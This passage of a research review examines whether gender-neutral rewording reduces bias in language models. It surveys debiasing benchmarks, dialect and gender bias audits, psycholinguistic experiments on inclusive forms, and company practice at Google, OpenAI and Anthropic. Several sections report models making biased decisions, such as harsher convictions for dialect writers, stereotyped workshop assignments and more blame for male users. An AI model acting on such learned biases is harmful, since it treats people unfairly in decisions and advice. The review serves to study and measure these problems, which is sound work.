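| Sorting into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Guessing the original leaning | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide bias. They warned that a program screening job applications could still learn from stereotypically male words to favour men, even without using "he". They did not test such a program, and the methods they examined edit the numbers that represent words rather than the text itself. Counting gendered pronouns after word replacement has a similar limitation, because it measures only one sign of bias, which a developer can remove while others remain.

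### Association tests after word swapping

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* comes closer to testing word-level repair, because one of its five methods was CDA. The researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 further on Wikipedia sentences with group words swapped, such as "mosque" for "church", and ran the same bias tests before and after. One of the tests, SEAT, compares a model's internal representations of sentences to measure, for example, whether female words are closer to family words and male words to career words. A score of zero means no difference.

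| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.492 |
| BERT, after CDA | 0.722 | 0.569 | 0.339 |
| GPT-2, original | 0.113 | 0.448 | 0.376 |
| GPT-2, after CDA | 0.480 | 0.139 | 0.138 |

Swapping gendered words strengthened gender associations, while the equivalent swaps for race and religion weakened theirs. On StereoSet, the share of gender stereotypes that GPT-2 preferred rose from 62.65% to 64.02%, and BERT's fell from 60.28% to 59.61%. These results somewhat support the objection for gender, but less so for race and religion.

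SEAT may be unreliable. It found no significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, which the researchers considered a reason to doubt the test. A method that repeatedly removes whatever a classifier uses to recognise gender reduced BERT's score to 0.204 but did not help GPT-2. Better bias scores often came with worse language modelling. Both models are much older and smaller than today's chatbots.

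### Dialect prejudice behind positive statements

A chat model can describe a group in flattering words and still rate its members harshly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. One text begins "I be so happy" in African American English and "I am so happy" in standard American English. They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 African American English tweets paired with standard English translations and on unpaired tweets in each variety.

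When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, such as "brilliant". The strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy", when African American English was the only cue to a speaker's race. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain these negative associations.

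The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the writers of African American English and 62.1% of the writers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the writers of African American English and 22.8% of the writers of standard English. No real court would decide a case this way, but the models had no legitimate reason to treat the writers differently, because the paired texts were translations of each other.

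Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained using human ratings of its replies. They scored how favourable each model's associations were on a scale from -2 to 2.

| Model | When the prompt names African Americans | When the prompt contains only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.221 | -1.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.047 | -1.029 |

The gap between the two columns grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that the training made this discrepancy worse, but the whole increase came from more favourable statements about African Americans when the group was named. The dialect score did not change significantly, so the training left the model's treatment of people who write in the dialect much as it was.

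### Models that pass direct tests

GPT-4 did very well on several established bias tests. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, for example, it correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave GPT-4 and seven other chat models two less direct tests modelled on psychological research.

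The first asks a model to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", next to every word on a list. The score is calculated as follows:

bias = share of "girl" choices that fit the stereotype + share of "boy" choices that fit it − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 put "girl" next to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" next to five sciences and two humanities subjects. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, whereas a model without a preference would average zero. In another, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1. Because the test forces the model to choose, it does not show how often a chatbot would express such an association unprompted.

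In the second test, the model makes a decision about two people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommended one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. It tended to assign Julia to weddings and Ben to management. The researchers tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average across the models, bias was significant for 19 of the 21 in each test, though weaker in decisions than in word associations. It was also weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time.

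A neutral rewriter could change "her" to "their" in such a recommendation, but the reply would still have Julia lead the wedding workshop. A detector might not flag the reply. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it mostly failed to identify the bias.

Research on reducing implicit bias is still limited, according to Lin and Li (2025) in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that methods aimed at explicit bias may not affect implicit associations.

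### Replies to language associated with women

Bias can also affect the quality of the help a user gets. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice, once adding features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely", and "we" instead of "I", and once removing them. The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models.

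Replies to the version associated with women were generally easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's replies were also less formal, on a measure that compares noun-like with verb-like wording. Its emails scored 60.2 for the women-associated version and 63.1 for the other, and its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7. Asking the model to sign off with a typically male or female name made almost no difference. OpenAI has separately studied the effect of users' names in ChatGPT.

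A word list would find nothing to correct in these replies. But the study is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than the press coverage suggests. For example, Dobson (2026) reports in *When 'I think' costs you* that language associated with men produced longer replies, but the study's detailed results show this clearly only for GPT-4's emails. Simpler wording is also not always worse, especially in an email.

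The rewritten requests were somewhat artificial. Three people rated how realistic the requests seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The versions associated with women averaged 3.35, compared with 4.33 for the versions associated with men and 4.37 for real requests. Some rewrites also changed the task. One student had asked for help writing an email to a professor, but the version associated with women asked for guidance on how to write one, which could reasonably lead to advice instead of a draft. In another case, GPT-4 referred to a sailing instructor as "her", though the original did not mention the instructor's gender. Kotek and colleagues found the same kind of addition in *ProText*.

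Van Koevering and Field argue that the models did more than copy the user's style, because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports this result as showing that mirroring explains at most about a third of the differences. But the 34% is a share of the variation among all replies, much of which probably comes from the different tasks, so mirroring could explain a small part of that variation and still cause the entire difference between the two versions. A separate, more informative analysis found that the hedges and similar features that carried over into the replies explained only part of the difference, and only on some measures.

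Dunham also quotes Van Koevering as saying that an AI judge chose the replies to male-associated language "most of the time". In 105 comparisons, the judge rated the writer of the reply to male-associated language more competent 25 times and the other writer more competent 11 times. It scored 67 comparisons as ties and gave two unusable answers.

### Harsher judgement of men

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a bias against men in newer models. Its test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, the user has spent a beekeeping business's winter sugar budget on something else and insists that their partner trust the decision. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". The table shows how often five of the ten models placed the full blame on the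 user.

| Model | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public disputes: man | Public disputes: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Across all ten models, the gap averaged about 23 percentage points for couples and 6 for public disputes. Replies to women also contained more empathy and fewer condemning words. The gap tended to be smaller for more serious misconduct, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce it in the models tested.

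Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies and could probably often infer the user's gender from phrases such as "your girlfriend". GPT-5.4 found gaps in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, but the two models could share a bias. A check by three people who did not know the user's gender is therefore more reassuring. Their majority judgements agreed with the automatic scores in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure.

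Much of the larger gap for couples may come from protectiveness towards women rather than harshness towards men. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, changing the user from a man to a woman in these scenarios also changes the partner from a woman to a man. The newsletter describes an October 2026 preprint that varied the two genders separately in 11,270 disputes from Reddit. The odds that a model blamed the user were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high if the other person was a woman, and 9% to 52% lower if the user was a woman. The public disputes did not state the other person's gender, so the smaller gap there is better evidence of harshness towards men themselves.

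### Editing the reply or the question

Replacing gendered words in a finished reply cannot change the decision it contains. For example, a reply that puts all the blame on a man still does so after a rewriter changes "girlfriend" to "partner". A reply rewriter therefore cannot fix the problems that the audits of decisions, writing quality and blame found. None of these audits tested whether retraining a model on neutral replies would help.

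Hofmann and colleagues compared models before and after training with human feedback, which rewards whole replies rather than particular words. The survey's results for CDA are more direct evidence, but they concern balanced text. The closest evidence for neutral text is that the fine-tuned GPT-2 still preferred "men" after neutral nouns. Neither the CDA results nor the GPT-2 experiment tested decisions about people.

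Editing the question can have a much larger effect. The two versions of a GAMA-Bench scenario differ only in gendered words. If a program changed "I am a man" to "I am a person" and "girlfriend" to "partner", the two versions would become identical, and any remaining difference between the answers would be due to chance. A program could also remove hedges from a request for an email or translate a dialect into standard English.

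Standardising prompts can remove details that matter to the user. Gender can be relevant to a question about health or personal safety, and a user may have chosen a cautious tone deliberately. Van Koevering and Field mention standardisation as an option but warn that it could be paternalistic. They would prefer models to adapt a document to its intended reader rather than to the style of the request.

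### The case for a partial repair

Biased wording can do harm even if it has no effect on decisions. Hofmann and colleagues distinguish representational harm, which comes from how a text portrays a group, from allocational harm, which comes from an unfair distribution of resources such as jobs. A slur in a chatbot's reply is a representational harm, and worth removing, whether or not the same model would produce fair hiring decisions for the group.

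A repair can also be useful without being complete. In Gonen and Goldberg's test, hard debiasing raised the classifier's error rate from 1.75% to 11.12%, so it removed some of the gender information but far from all of it. A developer can use a rewriter to fix pronouns and other methods to reduce bias in decisions. Removing every association may not be desirable. Bai, Wang and colleagues note that a model without such associations might be unable to recognise stereotypes, which a bias detector has to do.

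The objection is therefore more convincing against the claim that neutral wording reduces bias in general than against the method itself. A developer who reports fewer gendered words has shown that the wording changed, but if the developer calls this a general reduction in bias, users may trust the chatbot with decisions it hasn't been tested on. Hofmann and colleagues warn that human feedback carries the same risk, because people could see less overt prejudice and conclude that racism in language models has been solved.

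### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether retraining on neutral wording changes more than a model's wording by running the same audit before and after retraining. They would audit the original chat model and three copies fine-tuned on its own replies: one on the unedited replies, one on neutral versions and one on balanced versions. The three training sets should be the same size, and the researchers should repeat each training run several times.

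All four versions would then answer the same questions, such as which workshop Julia and Ben should lead. The questions must keep the names and genders, because the audit tests whether they affect the decision. The answers should have a fixed format, so a scorer can record the decision without being influenced by the wording. The researchers would count gendered words separately, in ordinary replies.

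If the copy trained on neutral replies used fewer gendered words than the copy trained on unedited replies but made equally biased decisions, the objection would be correct for that model and those decisions. If its decisions were also less biased, retraining would have changed some of the associations behind the words. Comparing the neutral copy with the balanced copy would show which kind of text reduces bias more.

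The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the copy trained on unedited replies makes the stereotyped choice in 70% of decisions and the copy trained on neutral replies does so in 65%. Researchers would need about 1,400 independent decisions from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That is feasible, since Bai, Wang and colleagues used 33,600 prompts for eight models, or about 4,200 per model. Adding Hofmann and colleagues' dialect pairs would also show whether a repair aimed at gendered words affects racial bias.

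## Experiments with readers of gender-neutral wording

Neutral wording that changes what readers think could be worthwhile even if the model behind it keeps its old associations. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether wording has this effect, mostly by comparing masculine generics with neutral forms and with paired forms such as "he or she". Masculine generics usually make readers think more of men. Neutral forms tend to reduce this bias, but less reliably than paired forms. Nearly all the evidence comes from sentences that researchers wrote, not from chatbots.

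### How researchers find out whom readers imagine

The simplest method is to show participants a word for a group, such as "joggers", and ask them to estimate what percentage of the group are women. This is quick, but participants may guess the purpose of the experiment and adjust their answers.

The purpose of the sentence-continuation task, which Bartl and colleagues adapted for language models, is harder for participants to guess. Participants might read that the neighbours were walking through the station, then that several of the women were not wearing coats. They decide as quickly as possible whether the second sentence can follow the first. If they say no, or take a long time to say yes, they probably imagined a group of men.

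Some experiments measure reading effort by using a computer to record how long participants spend on each part of a text, or a camera to track their eyes. Others come closer to practical consequences by asking people how much a job advert appeals to them or how well a candidate suits a post.

### Naming politicians, singers and athletes

The largest of these experiments used a different cover story. In *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) told 2,697 German speakers that the study was about media use and knowledge of celebrities. Participants named three people in each of six categories, such as politicians and singers, and the researchers counted the women. Only the form of the category word differed between groups. The table shows the sum of the six category averages, so the maximum is 18.

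| Form | Example | Women named by women | Women named by men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Politiker | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Neutral | "persons in the domain of politics" | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Pair | Politikerinnen und Politiker | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Gender star | Politiker*innen | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Capital I | PolitikerInnen | 9.3 | 6.9 |

The experiment repeated one from 2001 that had only 90 participants. In the original, the effect of using pairs and the capital I rather than the masculine form was 0.59 standard deviations (margin of error 0.14 to 1.04). In the repetition, it was 0.84. For pairs alone, it was 0.51.

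The capital I had the largest effect, partly because "PolitikerInnen" looks almost the same as the feminine "Politikerinnen". Of the participants who saw this form, 8% named only women, and most of them said they had thought the task asked only for women.

Participants named about 19% more women with neutral wording than with the masculine form, and about 19% more with pairs than with neutral wording. The difference between neutral and masculine was no longer significant after Brohmer and colleagues excluded 127 participants who, they say, had misread the prompt. But 127 is also the number of participants who named only men (81) or only women (46), so the exclusion seems to have removed everyone who named a single gender. Of the 81 who named only men, 64 had seen the masculine form. Many of those 64 had taken it to mean men only, which is the effect under study, so removing them was bound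 to shrink the effect.

Participants may have named few women after a neutral prompt because they named the people they saw most often in the media, rather than because they misread the prompt. They thought that men were more prominent in every category except singers.

The effect of wording was similar for participants with different political views and attitudes to inclusive language, although the experiment was not designed to detect small differences between these groups. It also cannot show whether the inclusive forms changed what came to mind or reminded participants that they ought to include women.

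Some experiments have not found that masculine generics favour men. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, cites null results from two other teams. According to *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (2021), the evidence for a male bias is most consistent for nouns that describe people's roles, in languages such as German, French and Norwegian. Most of this research considers only men and women, but Bartl and colleagues cite work by Sato and others (2025) as evidence that inclusive wording also makes readers think more of non-binary people.

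### Small changes in estimates

Wording can have only a tiny effect on the percentages people estimate. Tibblin, van de Weijer and colleagues (2022), in *There are more women in joggeur·euses than in joggeurs*, showed 1,018 French speakers 22 nouns for groups that earlier participants had rated as roughly half female. Neutral forms raised the estimated share of women by 1.6 percentage points compared with masculine forms. Contracted pairs, which join both endings with a dot as in "joggeur·euses", raised it by 2.6 points. The inclusive forms did not differ significantly from each other.

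Reversing the answer scale so that "100% women" was on the left raised the estimates by 0.9 points, more than half the effect of neutral wording.

The design limited how large an effect could appear. The nouns described gender-balanced groups and participants had to estimate the real proportions, so they could answer "about half" whichever form they read. The result shows that wording hardly changes what people believe about the makeup of such groups, but it is weaker evidence about whom they picture while reading.

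### Neutral nouns that readers still take as male

Timed tasks show a clearer difference between neutral and paired forms. In *The male bias can be attenuated in reading* (Tibblin, Granfelt and colleagues, 2023), 153 French speakers did the sentence-continuation task, each seeing only one form. The table converts the paper's odds into the chance that a typical reader accepted the second sentence.

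| Form in the first sentence | Accepted "men" | Accepted "women" |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine ("les voisins") | 96% | 78% |
| Neutral ("les locataires") | 96% | 91% |
| Full pair ("les voisines et voisins") | 97% | 98% |
| Contracted pair ("les voisin·es") | 89% | 97% |

Neutral forms removed most of the bias, but readers still accepted "women" significantly less often than "men". Full pairs removed the bias, while contracted pairs reversed it, making readers less willing to accept that the group included men. Response times, however, showed no significant difference between "women" and "men" after a neutral noun, whereas readers took about 12% longer to accept "women" after a masculine one.

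*Neutral is not fair enough* (Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet, 2023) did find a delay after neutral nouns. The first sentence referred to one person using a noun and article that don't reveal gender, such as "l'élève" (the student). The second sentence began with "he" or "she".

| Experiment and form | Time for "he" | Time for "she" |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral | 1,468 ms | 1,594 ms |
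| Second experiment, neutral | 1,394 ms | 1,575 ms |
| Second experiment, contracted pair | 1,446 ms | 1,467 ms |

In the first experiment, readers also answered fewer items correctly with "she" (84%) than with "he" (91%). Spinelli and colleagues suggest that readers may have learned to treat neutral French nouns as masculine because these nouns usually appear with masculine articles. Alternatively, readers may imagine a man whenever a text does not specify a gender.

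The participants were 117 psychology students, 108 of them women, so the size of the effect in other readers is uncertain. The comparison between forms was also imperfect because the contracted version changed "the student" to "a student" (un·e élève) as well as adding the feminine ending, though it is hard to see why the change of article alone would help "she".

The few results for English are similar. Spinelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read short descriptions of a job candidate in English or Swedish. "He/she" gave a more balanced impression of the candidate's gender than "the applicant" or singular "they". *Beyond She and He* (2025), which proposes a framework for research on neutral pronouns, is more favourable to neutral forms and concludes that both paired and neutral forms reduce the male bias of masculine generics.

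In a 2008 comparison that Tibblin and colleagues describe, French and German readers relied mainly on the masculine form of a noun to infer a person's gender, while English readers relied on their beliefs about the occupation. An English reader who sees "the nurse" is therefore likely to imagine a woman, even if the next word is "they". The French experiments avoided this problem by using nouns without strong stereotypes, but a chatbot also has to write about stereotyped occupations, such as nurse and carpenter.

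The choice of form depends on the aim. Pairs such as "he or she" make women more visible but leave out people who are neither men nor women. Neutral wording includes everyone, but it doesn't make any gender more visible. A developer who wants readers to picture more female engineers will probably do better with "he or she", or with an example about a particular woman, than with "they".

### Job adverts and candidates

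Whom a reader pictures matters most if it affects what people do. The main overview, *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016), describes a 1973 experiment in which women were reluctant to apply for jobs whose titles ended in "-man" and more interested when the advert used an unbiased title. In a mock job interview, women felt they belonged less when the interviewer used "he" for people in general than when the interviewer used the pair "he or she" or the neutral "one".

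In an Austrian experiment, participants thought men were better suited than women to a chief executive post when the advert used only the masculine title, but rated them equally suitable when it used both the masculine and feminine titles. The wording made no such difference for a lower-ranking project leader. Brohmer and colleagues also cite a study that casts doubt on the effect on candidates.

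Inclusive wording can harm the people it is meant to help. Italian participants found a woman less persuasive when the text called her "professoressa" than when it used the masculine "professore". In Poland, conservative participants rated women who applied with a feminine job title lower than women or men who applied with the masculine one. Both experiments tested feminine titles, not neutral ones, so the risk is greater for tools like the Polish rewriter, which mainly adds feminine forms.

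Sczesny and colleagues conclude that inclusive language can contribute significantly to reducing discrimination. This fairly describes its potential, but they give no effect sizes for these experiments, and several measured interest or ratings only once. None of the experiments followed real applications or hiring decisions.

### Reading speed and comprehension

Critics of inclusive French often argue that it makes texts hard to read. Tibblin, Gygax and colleagues (2026), in *Recognized but harder to integrate*, review four earlier experiments on this question, with mixed results:

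- In 2007, 39 Swiss readers slowed down when they first met a contracted pair, but the difference had lessened by the second and third time. Full pairs never slowed them down.
- In 2022, an exploratory eye-tracking study of 18 readers in Quebec found no significant effect of contracted pairs.
- In 2023, 256 Belgian readers showed no delay for either kind of pair. They took part online and also had to estimate the share of women after each text, which may have changed how they read.
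- In 2024, 30 readers in France spent longer on contracted pairs but not on the words that followed.

The 2026 paper's eye-tracking experiment found that readers recognise the inclusive forms but find them harder to fit into the sentence. Lund University's *New studies challenge the debate on the French language*, a summary of Tibblin's doctoral thesis, describes the difference in reading speed as "very small" and reports that the dotted form takes the longest. It also says that two studies with almost 1,200 participants found pairs better than neutral forms at bringing women to mind. Only the smaller study, with 153 participants, found this. In the other, the estimation study, the forms did equally well.

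None of these five experiments measured reading speed for neutral nouns. The sentence-continuation tasks suggest that neutral nouns slow readers little, if at all, since readers took no longer to accept "men" after a neutral noun than after a masculine one. But plural French nouns are a poor guide to English singular "they", which can leave a reader unsure who is doing what.

Sczesny and colleagues cite research in which inclusive texts were as readable and attractive as masculine ones and did not impair understanding. In an older experiment, participants read a text whose title referred to the psychologist and either "his work" or "their work". Two days later, men remembered more of the text if they had seen "his", and women remembered more if they had seen "their". A neutral pronoun can therefore help some readers and slightly disadvantage others.

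### Irritation and backlash

New forms irritate some readers because they conflict with habit, and many people associate them with a political movement. Sczesny and colleagues found that negative effects were most common soon after a reform began. In Sweden, attitudes to the new neutral pronoun "hen" improved over time.

Neutral wording probably provokes less opposition than the alternatives. Doyen and Todirascu chose collective nouns for their French rewriter partly because such nouns are less contentious than forms that add dots or change the spelling. Similarly, many of the recent rules that Brohmer and colleagues describe in German-speaking places such as Bavaria and Lower Austria ban the capital I and the gender star in public institutions and recommend pairs or neutral forms instead. In their experiment, pairs and neutral forms were the alternatives that brought the fewest women to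 mind. Neutral forms may be acceptable, and have little effect, because readers don't notice them.

### Neutral wording from a chatbot

Language models can influence what people write and think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their texts and their answers in a survey afterwards both shifted towards the side the assistant favoured. Unlike that assistant, a chatbot that writes "they" does not argue for a position, so it would probably have a weaker effect on opinions, if any.

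An effect on users' own wording is more plausible. Sczesny and colleagues describe a German experiment in which women used more inclusive forms after merely reading a text that contained them, while men did so only when something drew their attention to the forms. In other studies, training made English speakers use slightly more inclusive pronouns but did not change their attitudes. A chatbot could have a similar influence on a much larger scale. Bartl and colleagues, who tested models but not users, cite this possibility as a reason for studying how models handle inclusive language.

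Few studies have directly tested how people respond to neutral wording in a chatbot. Dinan and colleagues found that evaluators considered the more neutral chatbot as engaging as the original, but did not measure whether it changed the evaluators' ideas about men and women.

The experiments with printed sentences cannot fill this gap because they mostly compare masculine generics with inclusive forms, whereas a chatbot's typical error is to call an unnamed nurse "she" and an unnamed carpenter "he". Replacing "he" with "they" for the carpenter resembles the change these experiments tested and may make readers slightly more likely to think of a woman. None of them tested replacing "she" with "they" for the nurse, which should make readers less likely to think of a woman, if it has any effect.

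The experiments also measured reactions within minutes of reading a few sentences. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year might absorb its wording, stop noticing it or become annoyed by it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without neutral rewriting for several months, then compare the two groups' writing and whom they imagine in different jobs.

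## Observed practice in public chatbots and writing tools

Companies have been adjusting gendered wording in public products since at least 2018 by blocking words, suggesting replacements and writing rules for how their models should behave. But they have seldom published tests comparing a product with and without the change, so most of the evidence comes from their own announcements and from outsiders who try the finished product.

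### Gmail's block on gendered pronouns

In May 2018, Google added a sentence-completion feature to Gmail. It uses machine learning to suggest the rest of a sentence as the user types (Wu, 2018, *Smart Compose*). During testing, a Google researcher noticed that its suggestions referred to an investor as a man. KPBS's *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male* (2018) gives the example of someone writing about meeting an investor the following week.

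Google blocked Gmail's Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns because it thought the risk of guessing someone's gender wrongly and offending users was too high. After "I love", the tool might suggest "you" or "it" but never "him" or "her", according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*.

In November 2018, a Gmail product manager told Reuters about the decision to block gendered pronouns in Smart Compose suggestions, and some reports made it sound like a recent change. Google told Mashable that the block was already in place when the feature launched. The public therefore never used a version that suggested gendered pronouns, so outsiders could not compare the two.

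A block suits this kind of tool because users can easily type a missing word such as "her" themselves. The block prevents the tool from suggesting the wrong pronoun, but it also withholds correct suggestions, for example in an email about the writer's sister. A chatbot has to write the whole sentence, so to avoid a gendered pronoun it needs to use "they", repeat the noun or rephrase. Like any edit to finished output, the block leaves the model's associations unchanged.

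### Inclusive-language suggestions in Google Docs

On March 31, 2022, Google announced writing suggestions for Google Docs that would propose more inclusive words or phrases, warn about potentially inappropriate ones, and give advice on word choice, conciseness and the passive voice (Google, 2022). Vice's *Google’s AI-Powered ‘Inclusive Warnings’ Feature Is Very Broken* (2022) reported that business customers were getting the feature first and that it was on by default.

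The suggestions drew complaints within weeks. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the feature proposed "police officers" for "policeman" and "stay-at-home-spouse" for "housewife". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 177*, users said it also flagged "landlord" and "motherboard". Some critics objected to the politics, as reflected in the headline of Sky News' *Google Docs criticised for 'woke' inclusive language suggestions* (2022). Vice's reporter mainly found the interruptions annoying.

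These examples involve different mistakes. Flagging "motherboard" is a detection error, since a motherboard is a circuit board. Bartl and Leavy removed similar false matches, such as "ramen", from their catalogue by hand. "Landlord" is a more reasonable target because it has a feminine counterpart, but an obvious substitute such as "property owner" also covers people who rent to nobody. "Stay-at-home spouse" is accurate for a housewife but omits that she is a woman, which would be over-neutralisation if she had chosen the word "housewife" for herself.

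On April 25, less than four weeks after the announcement, The Washington Times reported that Google was pausing the feature while it examined the concerns. The episode shows that people can resent suggestions of neutral wording even when they are free to ignore them. Journalists and critics collect the conspicuous failures, so their examples can't establish how good the suggestions were overall. Estimating precision would require a random sample of suggestions, including the many uneventful ones like "firefighter" for "fireman", and the share that writers accepted.

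### Written rules for ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rules at the top level. Developers who build products on the models can change rules at the next level down, and users can change many others. The lowest level consists of guidelines that even a hint in the conversation can override. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, for instance, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

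Under the top-level fairness rule, a model that helps someone make a decision should ignore demographic details unless the law or the context makes them relevant. In the example, a user asks for scores from 1 to 5 for two identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, the first with the name Mike on it and the second with the name Maria. A model that gives Mike 5 and Maria 4.5 has broken the rule.

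The rule covers how a model treats people, so a model could write "they" for every student and still break it by marking Maria down. The rule also allows facts about groups. In another example, the model should report average test scores by ethnicity and parental education, and refusing to do so is a violation.

OpenAI handles wording more loosely. Its model should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it is quoting or citing a source, but users and developers can change this default. The model should also follow ordinary instructions, so it should normally write "chairman" or call a user "she" if the user asks.

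In a deliberately absurd example from OpenAI, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a yes or no. OpenAI treats "Yes" as the correct answer and counts both "No" and a long discussion of the complexities as violations. The example is about giving clear answers to easy questions, so it offers little guidance on which pronoun to use for an unnamed nurse.

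OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to the document between September 2025 and August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers, mental health and models that carry out tasks on their own. The summaries mention no change to the fairness rule or to pronouns.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as central to Constitutional AI, the method in which a model criticises and revises its own replies. A sentence in it about word choice could therefore influence the corrections Claude learns from.

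On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may change this default. "Neutral" here means acceptable to people of different political views, which is not the same as gender-neutral. "Firefighter" is probably both. "Pregnant people" mentions no gender, yet many readers would see it as taking a side in a political argument, and some would say the same of "pregnant women". A rewriting tool designed only to remove gendered wording would replace "pregnant women" with "pregnant people" without checking whether the new term is politically loaded.

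In Claude's constitution, Anthropic refers to Claude as "it" but allows that Claude may come to prefer another pronoun, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

In Anthropic's published test of political even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that the company was adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States, and cites instructions about respecting traditional values and institutions. The scores concern political answers, so a model with a high score could still use gendered wording, such as calling every carpenter "he".

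A company's written rules also don't prove that its models follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) proposes a way to check compliance. A program extracts statements from a company's rules, writes prompts that test them, and has the company's own model judge whether the replies comply. Failing this test shows a clear problem because both the rules and the judge are the company's own, but passing is weaker evidence because the judge may miss the same faults as the model it is judging.

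### OpenAI's study of users' names

The most extensive company study of bias in a public chatbot, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), used real ChatGPT requests to test whether users get different replies because of their names. ChatGPT may have a user's name from its memory of earlier chats or from a request to draft an email. OpenAI uses the term "first-person fairness" for fairness to the person using the chatbot, as distinct from fairness to, say, a job applicant whom the chatbot assesses for someone else.

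The study used a swap test, in which ChatGPT answered the same request twice, for example once for a user called John and once for a user called Amanda. GPT-4o then compared the two replies, without being told which name went with which, and assessed whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The study covered 6 models, 66 tasks in 9 domains, 2 genders and 4 racial or ethnic groups.

To protect privacy, the researchers had GPT-4o analyse the private conversations and saw only the overall patterns it reported. Human raters checked its judgements on a separate set of public chats, and agreed with them more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity. This is a sensible way to study sensitive data, though it assumes that GPT-4o judges private chats as well as public ones.

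OpenAI's researchers found that ChatGPT's answers were equally accurate whatever the user's name. GPT-4o classified differences between the replies as harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates. Long, open-ended answers were the most likely to contain a stereotype, and "Write a story" had the highest rate of any task. Reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred replies, significantly reduced these stereotypes.

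A rate of 0.1% is low for any one user, but it would mean a million stereotyped differences in every billion replies. Such a low rate is also hard to measure, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. OpenAI therefore looked for differences beyond what chance would produce. This method can cancel errors that affect both names equally, but not errors that GPT-4o makes more often for one gender.

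Names are also only one cue, and in Van Koevering and Field's tests, the style of a request affected GPT-4's replies more than names did. OpenAI's study mainly covered English text and common American names. Because it compares replies to different users, it can also miss a bias that affects everyone alike, such as making the hero of every story a man.

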